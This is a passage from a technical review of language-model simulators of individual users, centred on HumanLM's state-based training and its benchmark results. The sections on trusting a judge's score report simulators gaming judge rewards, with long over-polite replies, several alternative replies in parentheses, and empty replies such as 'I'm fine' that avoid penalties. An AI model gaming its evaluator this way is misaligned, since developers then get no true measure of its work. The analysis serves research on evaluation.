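Self-reports are also impractical for simulating replies to new posts, because you would have to show the person each post and ask about their states, when you could ask for their reply instead. They are more useful for checking a simulator or building the profile. Wu and colleagues built their profiles from participants' answers to questions such as how they express disagreement with a parent or boss.

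Inference by a model scales to any number of people and posts, but it misses what isn't in the text. Li and colleagues had five models label the same posts with 27 emotions or "neutral", and combined their answers by majority vote. The models found about half of the emotions the posts' authors had reported, and only 38% of the labels they gave matched the authors' (both figures are averages over the emotions). Human readers did worse. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and reported love, excitement and optimism, though the words contain almost no evidence of them. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and current ones would probably score higher, but no model can detect an emotion that left no trace in the text. A simulator has a harder task than these models and human readers, because they had the finished post, while it has to infer the emotion before the reply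 exists.

More text doesn't necessarily help. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could predict the questionnaire answers of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour from their private Instagram messages. With the better of two ways of searching the messages, the predictions' correlation with the real answers was 0.38 for how often participants discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For the other five questionnaires, which included feeling supported and belonging, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.06. The models often took a friend's kind message as evidence that the participant felt supported. They also mostly made the participants look more alike than they were. This suggests that a simulator can fairly safely infer a goal such as "asking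 for advice" from someone's messages, but not an emotion such as "comforted by the replies".

Models can also express more certainty about an interpretation without getting new evidence. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked them to explain what someone had done. They then asked three follow-up questions that added no evidence, and by the last one the models expressed more certainty. That question asked for a clearer answer, which could by itself explain the increase, but the answers were less certain when it was asked without the earlier conversation. A developer who keeps asking a simulator to reconsider someone's emotion may end up with a more confident entry that is no more accurate.

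The third option is for the developer to write the states. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a system that trains assistants on simulated users, does this and describes its state fields as "simulator-defined control variables, not measurements of a real user's mental state". Setting states by hand is useful for what-if questions, like the variations on Dana's reply, and for testing an assistant on users who are confused or losing patience. It is a mistake to read the result as a prediction, because the real Dana might never be sad about the library, and a sad reply in her style is no evidence that she would be. Hand-set states can also form combinations that rarely occur in people, such as outrage at a policy together with mild agreement.

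### Free text, order, blanks and examples

HumanLM's states are written in free text, with rules about what each entry must contain. Free text can name the target of an emotion, which separates irritation at a council from irritation at a neighbour. Fixed categories, such as anger on a scale from 1 to 5, lose this detail but are easier to compare and count. A system can use both. In the one built by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user rates each answer and writes down its thoughts about it. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that when a language model keeps rewriting a free-text record of the user's state during a long conversation, the record picks up formatting errors, its meaning drifts, and the model makes mistakes about when things happened. *ARGUS* therefore keeps the user's remaining tasks in a fixed structure that can be changed only through a few set operations. Free text is probably fine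 for a single comment under a news video.

The order of the fields matters because each entry depends on the ones the model has already written. With s₁ to s₆ for the six fields, p for the profile and x for the context:

P(s₁, …, s₆ | p, x) = P(s₁ | p, x) × P(s₂ | s₁, p, x) × … × P(s₆ | s₁, …, s₅, p, x)

The order of the fields matters in practice because the model only approximates each factor, and a mistake in an early field carries over into the later ones. With exact probabilities, any order would give the same result. HumanLM's format starts with belief and puts stance fourth. If the simulator gives Dana the belief that "people complain about any change", it will probably go on to have her support the new opening hours. Starting with stance would let the simulator react to the post first, but the belief could then become a justification for whatever stance it had picked. HumanLM doesn't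 compare different orders. During training it mostly avoids the issue by asking for one field at a time, but then nothing forces the separate answers to agree.

HumanLM's state format has no option to leave a field blank, so the simulator has to write an emotion even for someone who seems to have none. Other prompts allow for unknowns, at least in the profile. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which simulates users of a role-playing chatbot, builds a profile from 50 real exchanges. One of the profile's six headings is for anything that lacks evidence, conflicts or can't be determined. Another covers what makes the user leave, which can be inferred from the exchanges because they mark where the user quit.

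A slot for missing evidence only helps if the model uses it properly. In one of their set-ups, Ding and colleagues had the models record whether the messages were sufficient to support a conclusion, but their analysis of the models' reasoning found that the models didn't reliably identify when they weren't. The simulator also has to fill any blank when it writes the reply, and then the generic assumptions come back. When a field is uncertain, it's probably better to sample several plausible entries and write a reply for each. If Dana might be either irritated or sad, two replies represent that better than one reply that blends the emotions.

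The last choice is whether to include examples of the person's own writing, which make a large difference for an untrained model. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, predicted replies on X by 650 English-language users. When given only a written profile, it produced replies 4.9 times as long as the real ones. With up to 29 of the person's earlier replies instead, its replies were 1.1 times as long and closer in meaning to the real ones. Adding the profile to the earlier replies improved the results only slightly. About five examples were enough to keep the replies from being far too long.

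This isn't quite a test of profiles like HumanLM's, which include supporting quotations. Schwager and colleagues told the profile writer not to cite evidence, and their instructions didn't ask for reply lengths. Much of the benefit of examples also seems to come from showing the model what a social media reply looks like, since training on other people's replies fixed the length problem even when the model had no information about the person. But for anyone who is only prompting a model and has the person's past replies, it makes sense to include at least five of them with the profile. The six fields can then mainly cover what the person would say, because the examples already show how they write.

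## How is a model trained to infer the right states?

Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the simulator has to infer Dana's stance on the library from what it has already learned in training about people like her. Further training on many people's real replies can improve that inference. However, the data contain the replies but not the states behind them, so a developer needs a way to tell from a reply whether an inferred state was right.

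### Why copying past replies can fail

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty by training on the words alone. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for one reply is

loss = − Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, p, x)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the real reply, p is the profile and x is the context. Each word adds to the loss according to how improbable the model made it, regardless of how much it matters to the meaning. Suppose Dana wrote "I'd keep it open", and a model gave "open" a probability of 0.1 because it expected "shut". It had her opinion backwards, which adds −log 0.1 = 2.3 to the loss. A model that understood her opinion but gave her first word a probability of 0.1 gets the same 2.3. Most words in a reply are more like the first word than like "open", so a model can reduce its loss a lot by learning someone's habits of wording.

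Fine-tuning doesn't require an exact match, so in principle it can handle people who word the same view differently each time. The model can divide probability among the wordings, and with unlimited data it would also learn how likely each opinion is. But in practice there may be only a handful of replies per person. When Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, the simulated replies often took the opposite side to the real ones.

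### Scoring a reply by its states

HumanLM's training objective is to minimise the error defined earlier, which is the number of states that appear in only one of the two replies, real or simulated. If the real wildfire comment expresses sympathy, opposition to the cuts and sarcasm, and the simulated one expresses sympathy, opposition to the cuts and fear of another fire, the error is 2, because sarcasm is missing and fear is extra. Two replies that express the same states have an error of 0, even if they have no words in common.

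Nobody can list every possible state, so in practice a judge model estimates the match. It picks out one to three key points in the real reply and rates how well the simulated reply reflects each of them, from 0 to 1. The average of these ratings is the coverage, C. The judge then sets a penalty, P, also from 0 to 1, for content that is irrelevant, unsupported or contradictory. With m₁ to m_K for the ratings:

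C = (m₁ + … + m_K) / K

score = max(0, min(1, C − P))

Suppose the simulator answers the wildfire story with "Heartbreaking for those families. The officials have questions to answer, and so does whoever started the fire." The sympathy matches fully (1.0), the criticism of the cuts is vague (0.5) and the sarcasm is missing (0), so the coverage is 0.5. The real comment doesn't mention arson, so the judge might subtract a penalty of 0.2, which leaves 0.3.

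The rule follows the objective fairly closely, because coverage accounts for missing states and the penalty accounts for extra ones. But the objective counts every error equally, while the judge decides how much to deduct for an extra point. The judge also has instructions to penalise replies much longer than the real one, and to give 0 to any reply that just copies the context.

The scores also depend on how the judging is set up. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) applies the same rule to comments on political blog posts, but it uses a different judge model, makes a single request for all six fields and the reply, and judges each simulated comment alone. These differences make its scores lower than Wu and colleagues', so a score of 0.3 in one study can't be compared with 0.3 in the other.

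### How scores change the model

HumanLM learns from these scores through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each example, the model writes a group of outputs, and each output gets an advantage, which is its score r compared with the rest of the group:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

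Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Some software divides by n − 1 for the standard deviation, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.) Training then makes every word of the outputs with positive advantages more probable and every word of the others less probable. Earlier methods typically trained a second model, of about the same size, to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

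Because only the comparison matters, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as the scores above, even if the differences are just noise in the judge's ratings. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, whether the outputs were all excellent or all terrible. Equal scores are probably common on hard examples, because the scoring rule turns every negative result into 0.

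The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many outputs per prompt because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per prompt, but HumanLM uses four. In a group of four, a poor reply can easily get a positive advantage because the other three are worse.

### Why one score per reply is ambiguous

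Suppose three simulated replies to the wildfire story each match a different one of the three real states. One is sympathetic, one opposes the cuts and one is sarcastic. Each has a coverage of 1/3, so if their penalties are equal, all three advantages are zero. The model therefore can't learn from the scores that each reply matched a state the others missed.

A fourth reply that is both sympathetic and opposed to the cuts would score 2/3. Its advantage would be 1.73, and the other three would get −0.58 each. Training would then make the sarcastic reply less likely, although it was the only one that got the sarcasm right.

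Wu and colleagues call this problem combinatorial ambiguity. It probably slows learning more than it prevents learning. Over thousands of posts, a state that is usually right will tend to appear in higher-scoring replies. But with four outputs per post and a noisy judge, the model may need far more data than it has.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loss of information in *GDPO*, a study of models trained to meet several criteria at once, such as correct answers and limited length. A developer might add up the scores before applying GRPO to a group of two outputs, one of which meets neither criterion. The other output then gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both. They instead compute the advantages for each criterion separately and then add them, which worked better than ordinary GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding.

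But it wouldn't help with the three wildfire replies, because each is above average on one state and below average on two, and the three advantages still add up to zero. The developer has to score separate pieces of text to reward the sarcasm without rewarding the missing sympathy.

### Training one field at a time

HumanLM therefore writes states on their own during training, as well as full replies. One step for a single field works like this:

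1. The training program picks a field at random, such as stance, and prompts the model to write only that field for a given person and post.
2. The model writes four versions.
3. The judge receives the post, the real reply and all four versions. It finds the key points about stance in the real reply and scores each version against them.
4. GRPO converts the four scores into advantages and updates the model.

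For Dana, the four versions might be "strongly disagrees with closing the library on Saturdays", "somewhat disagrees with the new opening hours", "agrees with opening late on Wednesdays" and "strongly agrees with closing the library on Saturdays". The first would score highest because it has the right stance, and the right tone can't make up for a wrong stance.

The judge compares the four versions side by side because it can give vague and precise entries the same score when it rates them separately. Under GRPO, training would then not favor the precise entry. The training code that GitHub user ehejin (2026) submitted to the software library verl in *[recipe] feat* sends the whole group to the judge in one call, with different instructions for each field.

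Wu and colleagues train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, in batches of 32 with groups of four. GPT-5-mini is the judge during training. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the final tests, so that HumanLM can't do well just by having learned GPT-5-mini's preferences.

At test time, the model writes a reasoning trace and a reply without first filling in the six fields. Practice on separate fields can therefore help the reply only because the same parameters produce both. Wu and colleagues found that the example traces they examined broadly covered all six fields. But the judge doesn't score the trace separately. Under standard GRPO, every word of an output gets the same advantage, so a trace with a wrong belief becomes more likely whenever the reply after it scores well.

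The judge also relies only on the real reply. If Dana is sad about the library but writes only an angry question, an entry with "sadness" will score badly even though it's true. This training therefore teaches the model to infer the states that people show in their replies.

### Learning from states that another model wrote

A developer can also have a stronger model write the states and then fine-tune the simulator to reproduce them. Naous and colleagues did this to simulate people talking to a chatbot. Gemini 3.1 Pro read real conversations and wrote 238,636 states, each with five parts: the user's thoughts about the last answer, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant had followed the instructions, the type of reaction (critique, praise or neutral), and a short summary of any feedback. They trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes to write such a state before each message.

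The models with states had lower perplexity on real messages than models fine-tuned on the messages alone. This was true at every size, and the middle model's perplexity was 3.13 with states and 3.33 without. But the models with states were slightly worse at criticising the assistant when real users did. On that measure, the middle model scored 73.0 out of 100 with states and 74.4 without. Naous and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming more careful about starting a critique.

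This method is simpler than HumanLM's because it needs no judge during training, but it again teaches the simulator to reproduce one particular description of a state when many others would be just as accurate. HumanLM's judge can give the top score to any wording that fits the real reply. However, reinforcement learning can only reinforce states the model already writes some of the time.

### What happened during training

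In ehejin's reported run on the Reddit data, the average score rose from about 0.30 to 0.45 over 150 training steps, and scores on posts held out from training also rose. The model therefore improved as measured by its judge, but this result doesn't show whether the separate fields caused the improvement.

Wu and colleagues compared HumanLM with a model that also wrote reasoning traces but received rewards only for its replies. They saved both models every 25 steps and scored each saved version on 500 Reddit examples. Over the course of training, HumanLM's scores covered a wider range than the other model's, by 23% on average for the states and by 104% for the replies, which made its range of reply scores about twice as wide.

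Wu and colleagues conclude that the reply-only model was stuck because different combinations of states received similar scores, which gave it no consistent direction, while separate scores let HumanLM explore. The reply-only model's narrow range fits this explanation, and HumanLM also reached higher reply scores. But a wide range shows only that a model's average changed a lot, which would also happen if the model got worse and then recovered. It doesn't show how varied the model's outputs were at any one time, which is what exploration usually means in reinforcement learning.

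The comparison also doesn't show why the scores moved more. HumanLM was trained on short, varied tasks as well as full replies, and that training might have helped even if the fields had been different. A model trained to write all six fields together for a single combined score would be a better test of whether separate scores matter, but none of the seven comparison models was trained this way. The result covers only the Reddit data.

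Reply-only training may get stuck for a simpler reason, which is that real replies are harder to learn from than synthetic ones. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua, two of HumanLM's developers, describe an earlier experiment. They used ordinary GRPO to train one model on 10,000 replies written by a language model and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding similarity in meaning to the target reply. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones.

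Qwen3-8B assigned replies from GPT-4o-mini about the same probability as its own, while real replies varied much more and were less probable overall. Some real commenters mocked the poster or analysed how Reddit itself was changing. If none of the four outputs in a group does anything like that, GRPO cannot reinforce that behaviour. The model may be more likely to produce a short entry such as "make fun of the poster" by chance than a whole mocking reply, which would be another reason for separate fields to help.

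### Can a judge's score be trusted as a target?

The strongest evidence against training on a judge's scores comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to continue everyday conversations. A judge rewarded replies that matched the real one in meaning and information. The judge's scores kept rising, but the mean log-probability the model assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned before replying. Human raters who compared the model's replies with the real ones never preferred the model's. The model had learned to write long, over-polite replies, and sometimes to put several alternative replies in parentheses.

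They got better results by using the real reply's probability as the reward. Since the sum over all possible traces z is too large to compute, they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

log P(y | x) ≥ average over sampled traces z of log P(y | z, x)

In the earlier flood example, the resident's answer had a total probability of 0.74, whose logarithm is −0.30. The average of the logarithms is lower, at 0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 0.1 = −0.54. Training on this bound favors traces that make the real reply more probable, and it doesn't require a judge or a list of fields. The mean log-probability rose to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for ordinary fine-tuning.

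This doesn't show that HumanLM's training fails in the same way. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge as small as the model they were training, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. HumanLM uses a stronger judge than theirs and penalizes extra content. But penalties may not be enough, since Gandhi and colleagues found that adding a reward based on length led to other tricks.

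They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of how well a reply matched the speaker's intention and style correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, on 50 examples), so they left both criteria out of the reward. HumanLM's goal and communication fields cover much the same things, so its rewards for those fields may be especially noisy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no such collapse when they trained Qwen3-8B with a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM's, but without the separate states. They fine-tuned the model first and used a far larger judge. People who were asked to pick the real user's reply chose the simulated one 50% of the time in chatbot conversations and 52% of the time on Reddit, about the rate expected from guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gandhi and colleagues' method that left out direct training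 on the real replies. It did worse than the similarity reward, according to a judge.

They also object to any reward for matching one real reply, because the same person could have said many other things. Their own reward depends on how easily a judge can tell the simulated reply from the real one, given the person's history. With this reward, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time in chatbot conversations but only 50% on Reddit, where it had no clear advantage over the similarity reward.

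## Do explicit states bring the reply closer to what the person said?

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called Humanual to test whether higher scores in training also bring replies closer to what people write under new posts. It contains 216,000 replies by about 26,000 people, drawn from six public sources: comments on BBC and CNN videos on YouTube, Amazon book reviews, comments on political blog posts, messages to chatbots, the Enron emails, and replies in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel.

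Within each source, the earliest 90% of posts form the training set, the next 2% serve to monitor training, and the latest 8% form the test set. The training set therefore contains no test posts, but it does include earlier replies by every person in the test. Some tests cover fewer posts than the reply totals suggest. For example, the Reddit data has 45,716 replies but only 992 posts, so its test covers 79 posts.

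### HumanLM's scores

HumanLM's response alignment score averages 13.2 out of 100 over the six datasets, and the best comparison model averages 10.4. HumanLM also scores highest on each dataset. All the models have about 8 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 16.3%, although 13.2 is 27% more than 10.4. The 16.3% is the mean of the relative gains on the six datasets. In an invented example, if HumanLM scored 4.4 and 26 on two datasets where the best alternative scored 4 and 20, the gains would be 10% and 30%, with a mean of 20%. But the average scores would be 15.2 and 12, a gain of 27%, because the dataset with the higher scores affects the averages more. HumanLM's actual average is about three points higher on a 100-point scale.

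Its lead is smaller on the states themselves. These are the state alignment scores, averaged over the six fields:

| Dataset | People | Replies | HumanLM | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 10,900 | 43,273 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Book reviews | 209 | 40,136 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Reddit opinions | 4,567 | 45,716 | 35.5 | 33.4 |
| Political blogs | 5,303 | 50,273 | 18.4 | 17.1 |
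| Chatbot messages | 4,801 | 29,334 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Emails | 399 | 7,577 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The relative gains in this table average about 5%, so the states improved less than the replies. That is a little surprising if HumanLM's replies are better because its states are better, though the two scores needn't rise in proportion.

On the chatbot messages, a model trained by plain reinforcement learning on whole replies, without a reasoning trace, had a higher state average than HumanLM. HumanLM also trailed on belief in the Reddit dataset, where it scored 26.9 and Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, scored 29.8 with its built-in reasoning switched on and no further training. Across the 36 combinations of field and dataset, HumanLM had the highest score in 26 and tied in one. Counting the tie, that is 75%, slightly less than the 80% that Wu and colleagues report. Communication was the only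 field in which it led on every dataset.

The fairest comparison for HumanLM is with the reply-only model, which had the same starting point, data and training judge, and also writes a reasoning trace, but was rewarded only for its replies. HumanLM's replies scored 17% higher than this model's, and 38% higher than those of Qwen3-8B with reasoning and no further training. So only about half of the improvement over the untrained model could come from training on states.

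Good states don't guarantee a good reply. On the Enron emails, the reply-only model's states scored 26.4 on average, but its replies scored 4.78. This may be because work emails are largely about who sends which document to whom and by when, which the six fields don't cover.

### What people thought of the replies

Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare the models. Each participant wrote a reply to one of the 79 Reddit test posts, then saw simulated versions of it from HumanLM, the reply-only model and untrained Qwen3-8B with reasoning, in random order. None of the participants came from the training data, so the comparison also tests whether HumanLM works for new people.

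HumanLM's reply was the most similar to what the person said in 41.4% of comparisons, the untrained model's in 30.6% and the reply-only model's in 27.9%. Three equally good models would get about 33% each. HumanLM's similarity ratings were higher than the untrained model's (p = 0.028) and the reply-only model's (p = 0.003), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only whether HumanLM was better. A two-sided test would roughly double the first value to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

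It isn't clear how many people took part. The preprint gives 111 participants, but the abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, gives 37. Since 37 × 3 = 111, 37 people may each have done the task three times. According to the study's instructions, anyone who has done the task before will find their earlier answers already filled in, which fits this explanation, but neither version explains the difference. If people did repeat the task, a test that ignores this will usually give p-values that are too low, because three comparisons by one person are less informative than three by different people.

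The preprint also gives two figures, 68.6% and 55.9%, for the share of HumanLM's replies that participants rated as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. The lower figure is probably right, because 62 out of 111 is 55.9%, while no whole number out of 111 gives 68.6%.

The design may have favoured HumanLM slightly. Participants filled in the six fields for their own reply before they saw the simulated ones, which probably drew their attention to the qualities HumanLM was trained to match. A study without this step would better test whether people notice the similarity when they aren't looking for it.

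Participants also chose the reply-only model less often than the untrained one, although the judge model had scored the reply-only model's replies higher. The gap is three comparisons out of 111, so it could easily be chance. Still, the study gives no sign that reply-only training brought the replies closer to what these people wrote.

### Adding states to the same model

Naous and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they trained the same base models with and without states. They call the states, which record the user's view of the assistant's last answer, "latent evaluation states". These are the results for all three sizes, on 4,000 conversations kept out of training:

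| Gemma 3 model | Perplexity, without → with states | Statistical realism, without → with | Criticism score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 4.05 → 3.65 | 0.7502 → 0.7628 | 72.1 → 69.3 |
| 12 billion | 3.33 → 3.13 | 0.7729 → 0.8635 | 74.4 → 73.0 |
| 27 billion | 3.30 → 3.11 | 0.8590 → 0.8475 | 73.8 → 69.9 |

A perplexity of 4.05 means that the model gave each word (or piece of a word) of the real messages a probability of about 1/4.05, or 25%, on average, while 3.65 corresponds to 27%, so lower is better. The model wrote the state before it saw the real message, so the message couldn't have influenced the state. Guesses about users' reactions therefore made the users' real words easier to predict, for both the smaller models and the largest one. This is some of the best evidence that explicit states help, because it doesn't depend on a judge model's ratings.

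Statistical realism compares the simulated messages as a whole with the real ones on ten measures of vocabulary, grammar and information content:

realism = 1 − average over the ten measures of | simulated value / real value − 1 |

If the simulated messages were 20% too high on one of the ten measures and correct on the rest, the score would be 0.98. Explicit states improved the score at two of the three sizes. However, a simulator could get a perfect score even if it assigned every message to the wrong person.

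The criticism score combines the share of the simulator's criticisms that come where the real user also criticised the assistant and the share of the real user's criticisms that the simulator reproduces. The score fell by 1.4 to 3.9 points when the models wrote states, mainly because they missed more of the real criticisms.

Naous and colleagues then varied the content of the states in the 12-billion-parameter model. With only a rating, the criticism score rose to 76.4, but perplexity was 3.63, worse than with no state. With only the written thoughts, the criticism score was 71.2 and perplexity was 3.29. The rating seems to help the simulator with whether to complain, and the written thoughts with what to write. All five parts together gave the lowest perplexity.

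In 909 conversations about mathematics and writing, ratings by the simulators with states correlated with real users' ratings at between 0.38 and 0.40. Ratings by ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma models, prompted to play the user, correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. At the largest size the difference was small, and the prompted model did slightly better on mathematics.

This experiment has two limits as evidence about simulating individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the states for training, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini's analysis of the conversations rather than from the use of states. The models also had no profile of the user. The states helped them predict what chatbot users write, but Naous and colleagues didn't test whether the states help distinguish between users who make the same request.

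### Tests by other groups

HumanLM's lead is much less clear in other groups' tests. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of models on 100 examples from each Humanual dataset. It used a different judge, GPT-5-nano, and a different rubric, which produced far higher scores than Wu and colleagues', so the two papers' scores can't be compared directly.

Under this rubric, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.5 over the six datasets. Zhou and colleagues give only the best score among HumanLM and three other specialised simulators on each dataset, and these best scores average 37.3. HumanLM's average can't be higher than that, so it did no better than Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. The only released version of HumanLM was trained on the Reddit data, which could explain poor results on the other five datasets. But on the Reddit data itself, HumanLM scored at most 37.4, and Qwen3-8B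 scored 37.2. With 100 examples, a real difference of a few points could go unnoticed.

Larger models did better without any training for the task. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 44.2 and GPT-5.5 43.0. Wu and colleagues compared HumanLM only with models of its own size, so their results don't show that a small model with explicit states is a better choice than a strong general one. Zhou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter simulator, OSim, averaged 44.9. Its training included millions of human interactions and Humanual's training data, but no separate rewards for beliefs, emotions or other states, so such rewards aren't necessary for a large improvement on this benchmark.

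*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also compared HumanLM with Qwen3-8B on a collection of tests that Zhou and colleagues assembled, covering conversation, social skills, reasoning about other people's minds, role play and judgement. HumanLM scored 49.6 and Qwen3-8B 49.7. HumanLM was about two points better at role play and one point worse at conversation. Training with explicit states on one kind of data didn't make HumanLM a better simulator of people in general.

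MIMESIS, the simulator that Phan and colleagues built, also writes private thoughts. Some of its training examples use reasons that chatbot users gave for their own messages, rather than reasons that a judge or another model inferred. The version with 9 billion parameters scored 65.7, while the model it started from scored 50.5. But it was also trained on ordinary conversations and on many of the tested skills, so the gain doesn't show how much the users' reasons contributed.

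### Saying the same thing and sounding human

Whether a reply makes the target person's point is separate from whether it sounds natural. HumanLM's worst published result measures only naturalness. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had several simulators play users who ask a chatbot for help. Only 1.4% of the conversations with HumanLM passed as natural, compared with 71.8% for the team's own simulator, UserLM-2.0.

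Each simulator ran four conversations on each of 2,000 tasks. Three classifiers estimated whether the simulated user's messages came from a person. One was trained to recognise that particular simulator, another was trained on all the simulators together, and the third was Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one classifier gave a score of 0.5 or more for human authorship. HumanLM used a median of 315 words for each part of the task it conveyed, compared with 34 for real users, and half of its messages conveyed no part of the task.

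HumanLM wasn't trained for this task. Gul and colleagues used the Reddit version, which was trained to comment on family quarrels, because the other versions weren't available. In their test, it had to write requests for help with things like documents and code. It also received a description of a task instead of a person's profile. Since there was no target person, the result doesn't measure whether HumanLM gets people's opinions right.

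The unfamiliar setting probably explains only part of the poor result. Assistant models that Gul and colleagues prompted to play users passed only 2% to 10% of the time, even though chatbot conversations are their usual setting. Simulators that had first learned to reproduce real users' messages passed 41% to 72% of the time. HumanLM started from an assistant model and went straight to reinforcement learning, so it may have kept much of the assistant's voice. Fine-tuning on human text before training on states might fix this. However, the simulators that passed more often had an advantage here because they had also learned from chatbot conversations.

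In Wu and colleagues' own study of HumanLM, 76.6% of participants rated its Reddit replies "quite natural" or "indistinguishable from humans", compared with 72.1% for the untrained model. If there were 111 comparisons, that is a difference of five comparisons. The preprint's abstract calls HumanLM's human-likeness "competitive", while the abstract on the ICML website claims the highest score.

Wang and colleagues found the same separation between content and style in one set of experiments. On Reddit, GPT-5 matched the content of the real replies notably well, probably because its long replies covered more of the key points, but a judge model could easily tell them from the real ones. Training a smaller model to match content improved its content scores but didn't make its replies significantly harder for the judge to tell from real ones. Training it instead to be indistinguishable from the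 person improved it on both measures.

Even the indistinguishable replies could score very low for content. In one set-up, they scored 4.7 out of 100 on chatbot conversations and 3.3 on Reddit. A reader might well think Dana wrote such a reply, although it makes few of the points she made. It could be good enough for testing whether a chatbot can handle terse, impatient users, but it would be no use to a council that wants to know what Dana thinks of its library hours.

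### How much weight can the scores bear?

Most of HumanLM's evidence depends on judge models. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5-mini as judge for the final test, but both used the same scoring instructions. HumanLM and the reply-only model had therefore been trained to score well under the instructions used to test them, while the untrained and fine-tuned models had not. This is another reason to give more weight to the 17% gain than to the 38% gain.

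To check their results, Wu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro score the political blog data. It ranked the models in the same order, with HumanLM first, so HumanLM's lead there is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude's scoring. But the check covers only one of the six datasets, and two language models given the same instructions could share mistakes, such as favoring clearly stated opinions.

The other check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. HumanLM's replies had an average similarity of 45.7 to the real ones, compared with 43.7 for the reply-only model and 42.5 for the untrained model. Without the chatbot data, HumanLM's lead over the reply-only model falls from 2.0 points to 1.2, and on Reddit HumanLM is slightly behind. The table also lists 46.21 for HumanLM on both the Reddit and the chatbot data,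 which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Texts that express opposite stances can also get similar numbers. For example, "keep the library open on Saturdays" and "close the library on Saturdays" share a subject and most of their words.

Judges can also reward replies that no one would consider close to the original. When Zhou and colleagues trained simulators on Humanual with a judge that subtracted points for mistakes, the replies shrank to "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", because a reply with little content contains few mistakes. In Gandhi and colleagues' work, replies instead grew long and over-explicit. HumanLM's rule gives no credit for an empty reply because it also requires the reply to cover the key points of the real one, but it could still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

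A judge model may be good at spotting the flaws in today's simulators and still be easy to fool for a simulator that trains against it for hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and groups of about six people to pick out the real reply, for 50 people in each of two settings. In most conditions, Claude was at least as accurate as the human majority. But Gul and colleagues found that training with rewards from a judge model made a simulator less natural. Only 14.0% or 24.5% of its conversations passed, depending on how the judge scored them, compared with 42.0% when training had no reward for naturalness. They got around this by retraining their classifier every 25 steps, so that it kept up with changes in the simulator's writing.

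Real replies don't always get the highest scores. Wang and colleagues had a judge rate how specific each reply was to the conversation and how well it fitted the person's history. On chatbot conversations, two of the models scored higher than the people they were simulating. Real users change the subject, ignore half of an answer or type only a few words, which lowers their scores when a judge rates relevance. Wu and colleagues instead compare each simulated reply with the person's actual reply, which at least avoids penalising the real reply for being odd.

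Some measures don't require anyone to rate the text. Phan and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-5.5 a set of customer service tasks and counted how often it succeeded with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82% to 84% of the time with leading AI models playing the customer, because those customers were too helpful. With simulators trained for the purpose, the success rate was within about ten percentage points of the human figure. This is a useful test for simulated users in general, and a similar test for an individual could check a concrete outcome, such as whether the person accepted an offer.

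The biggest gap in HumanLM's evaluation is that nobody knows how well a real person's second reply to a post would score against their first. Test-retest agreement gives a ceiling for survey answers, but there is no such figure for the free-text replies in Humanual. Suppose Dana's real reply about the library makes three points: half empty isn't empty, Saturday is her only free day, and the council should have asked shift workers. Two weeks later she answers the same post again. She repeats the point about Saturdays, forgets the other two and complains about the heating. Under HumanLM's scoring rule, her coverage is 1/3. If the judge deducts 0.2 for the heating, her score is 0.13, almost exactly HumanLM's average.

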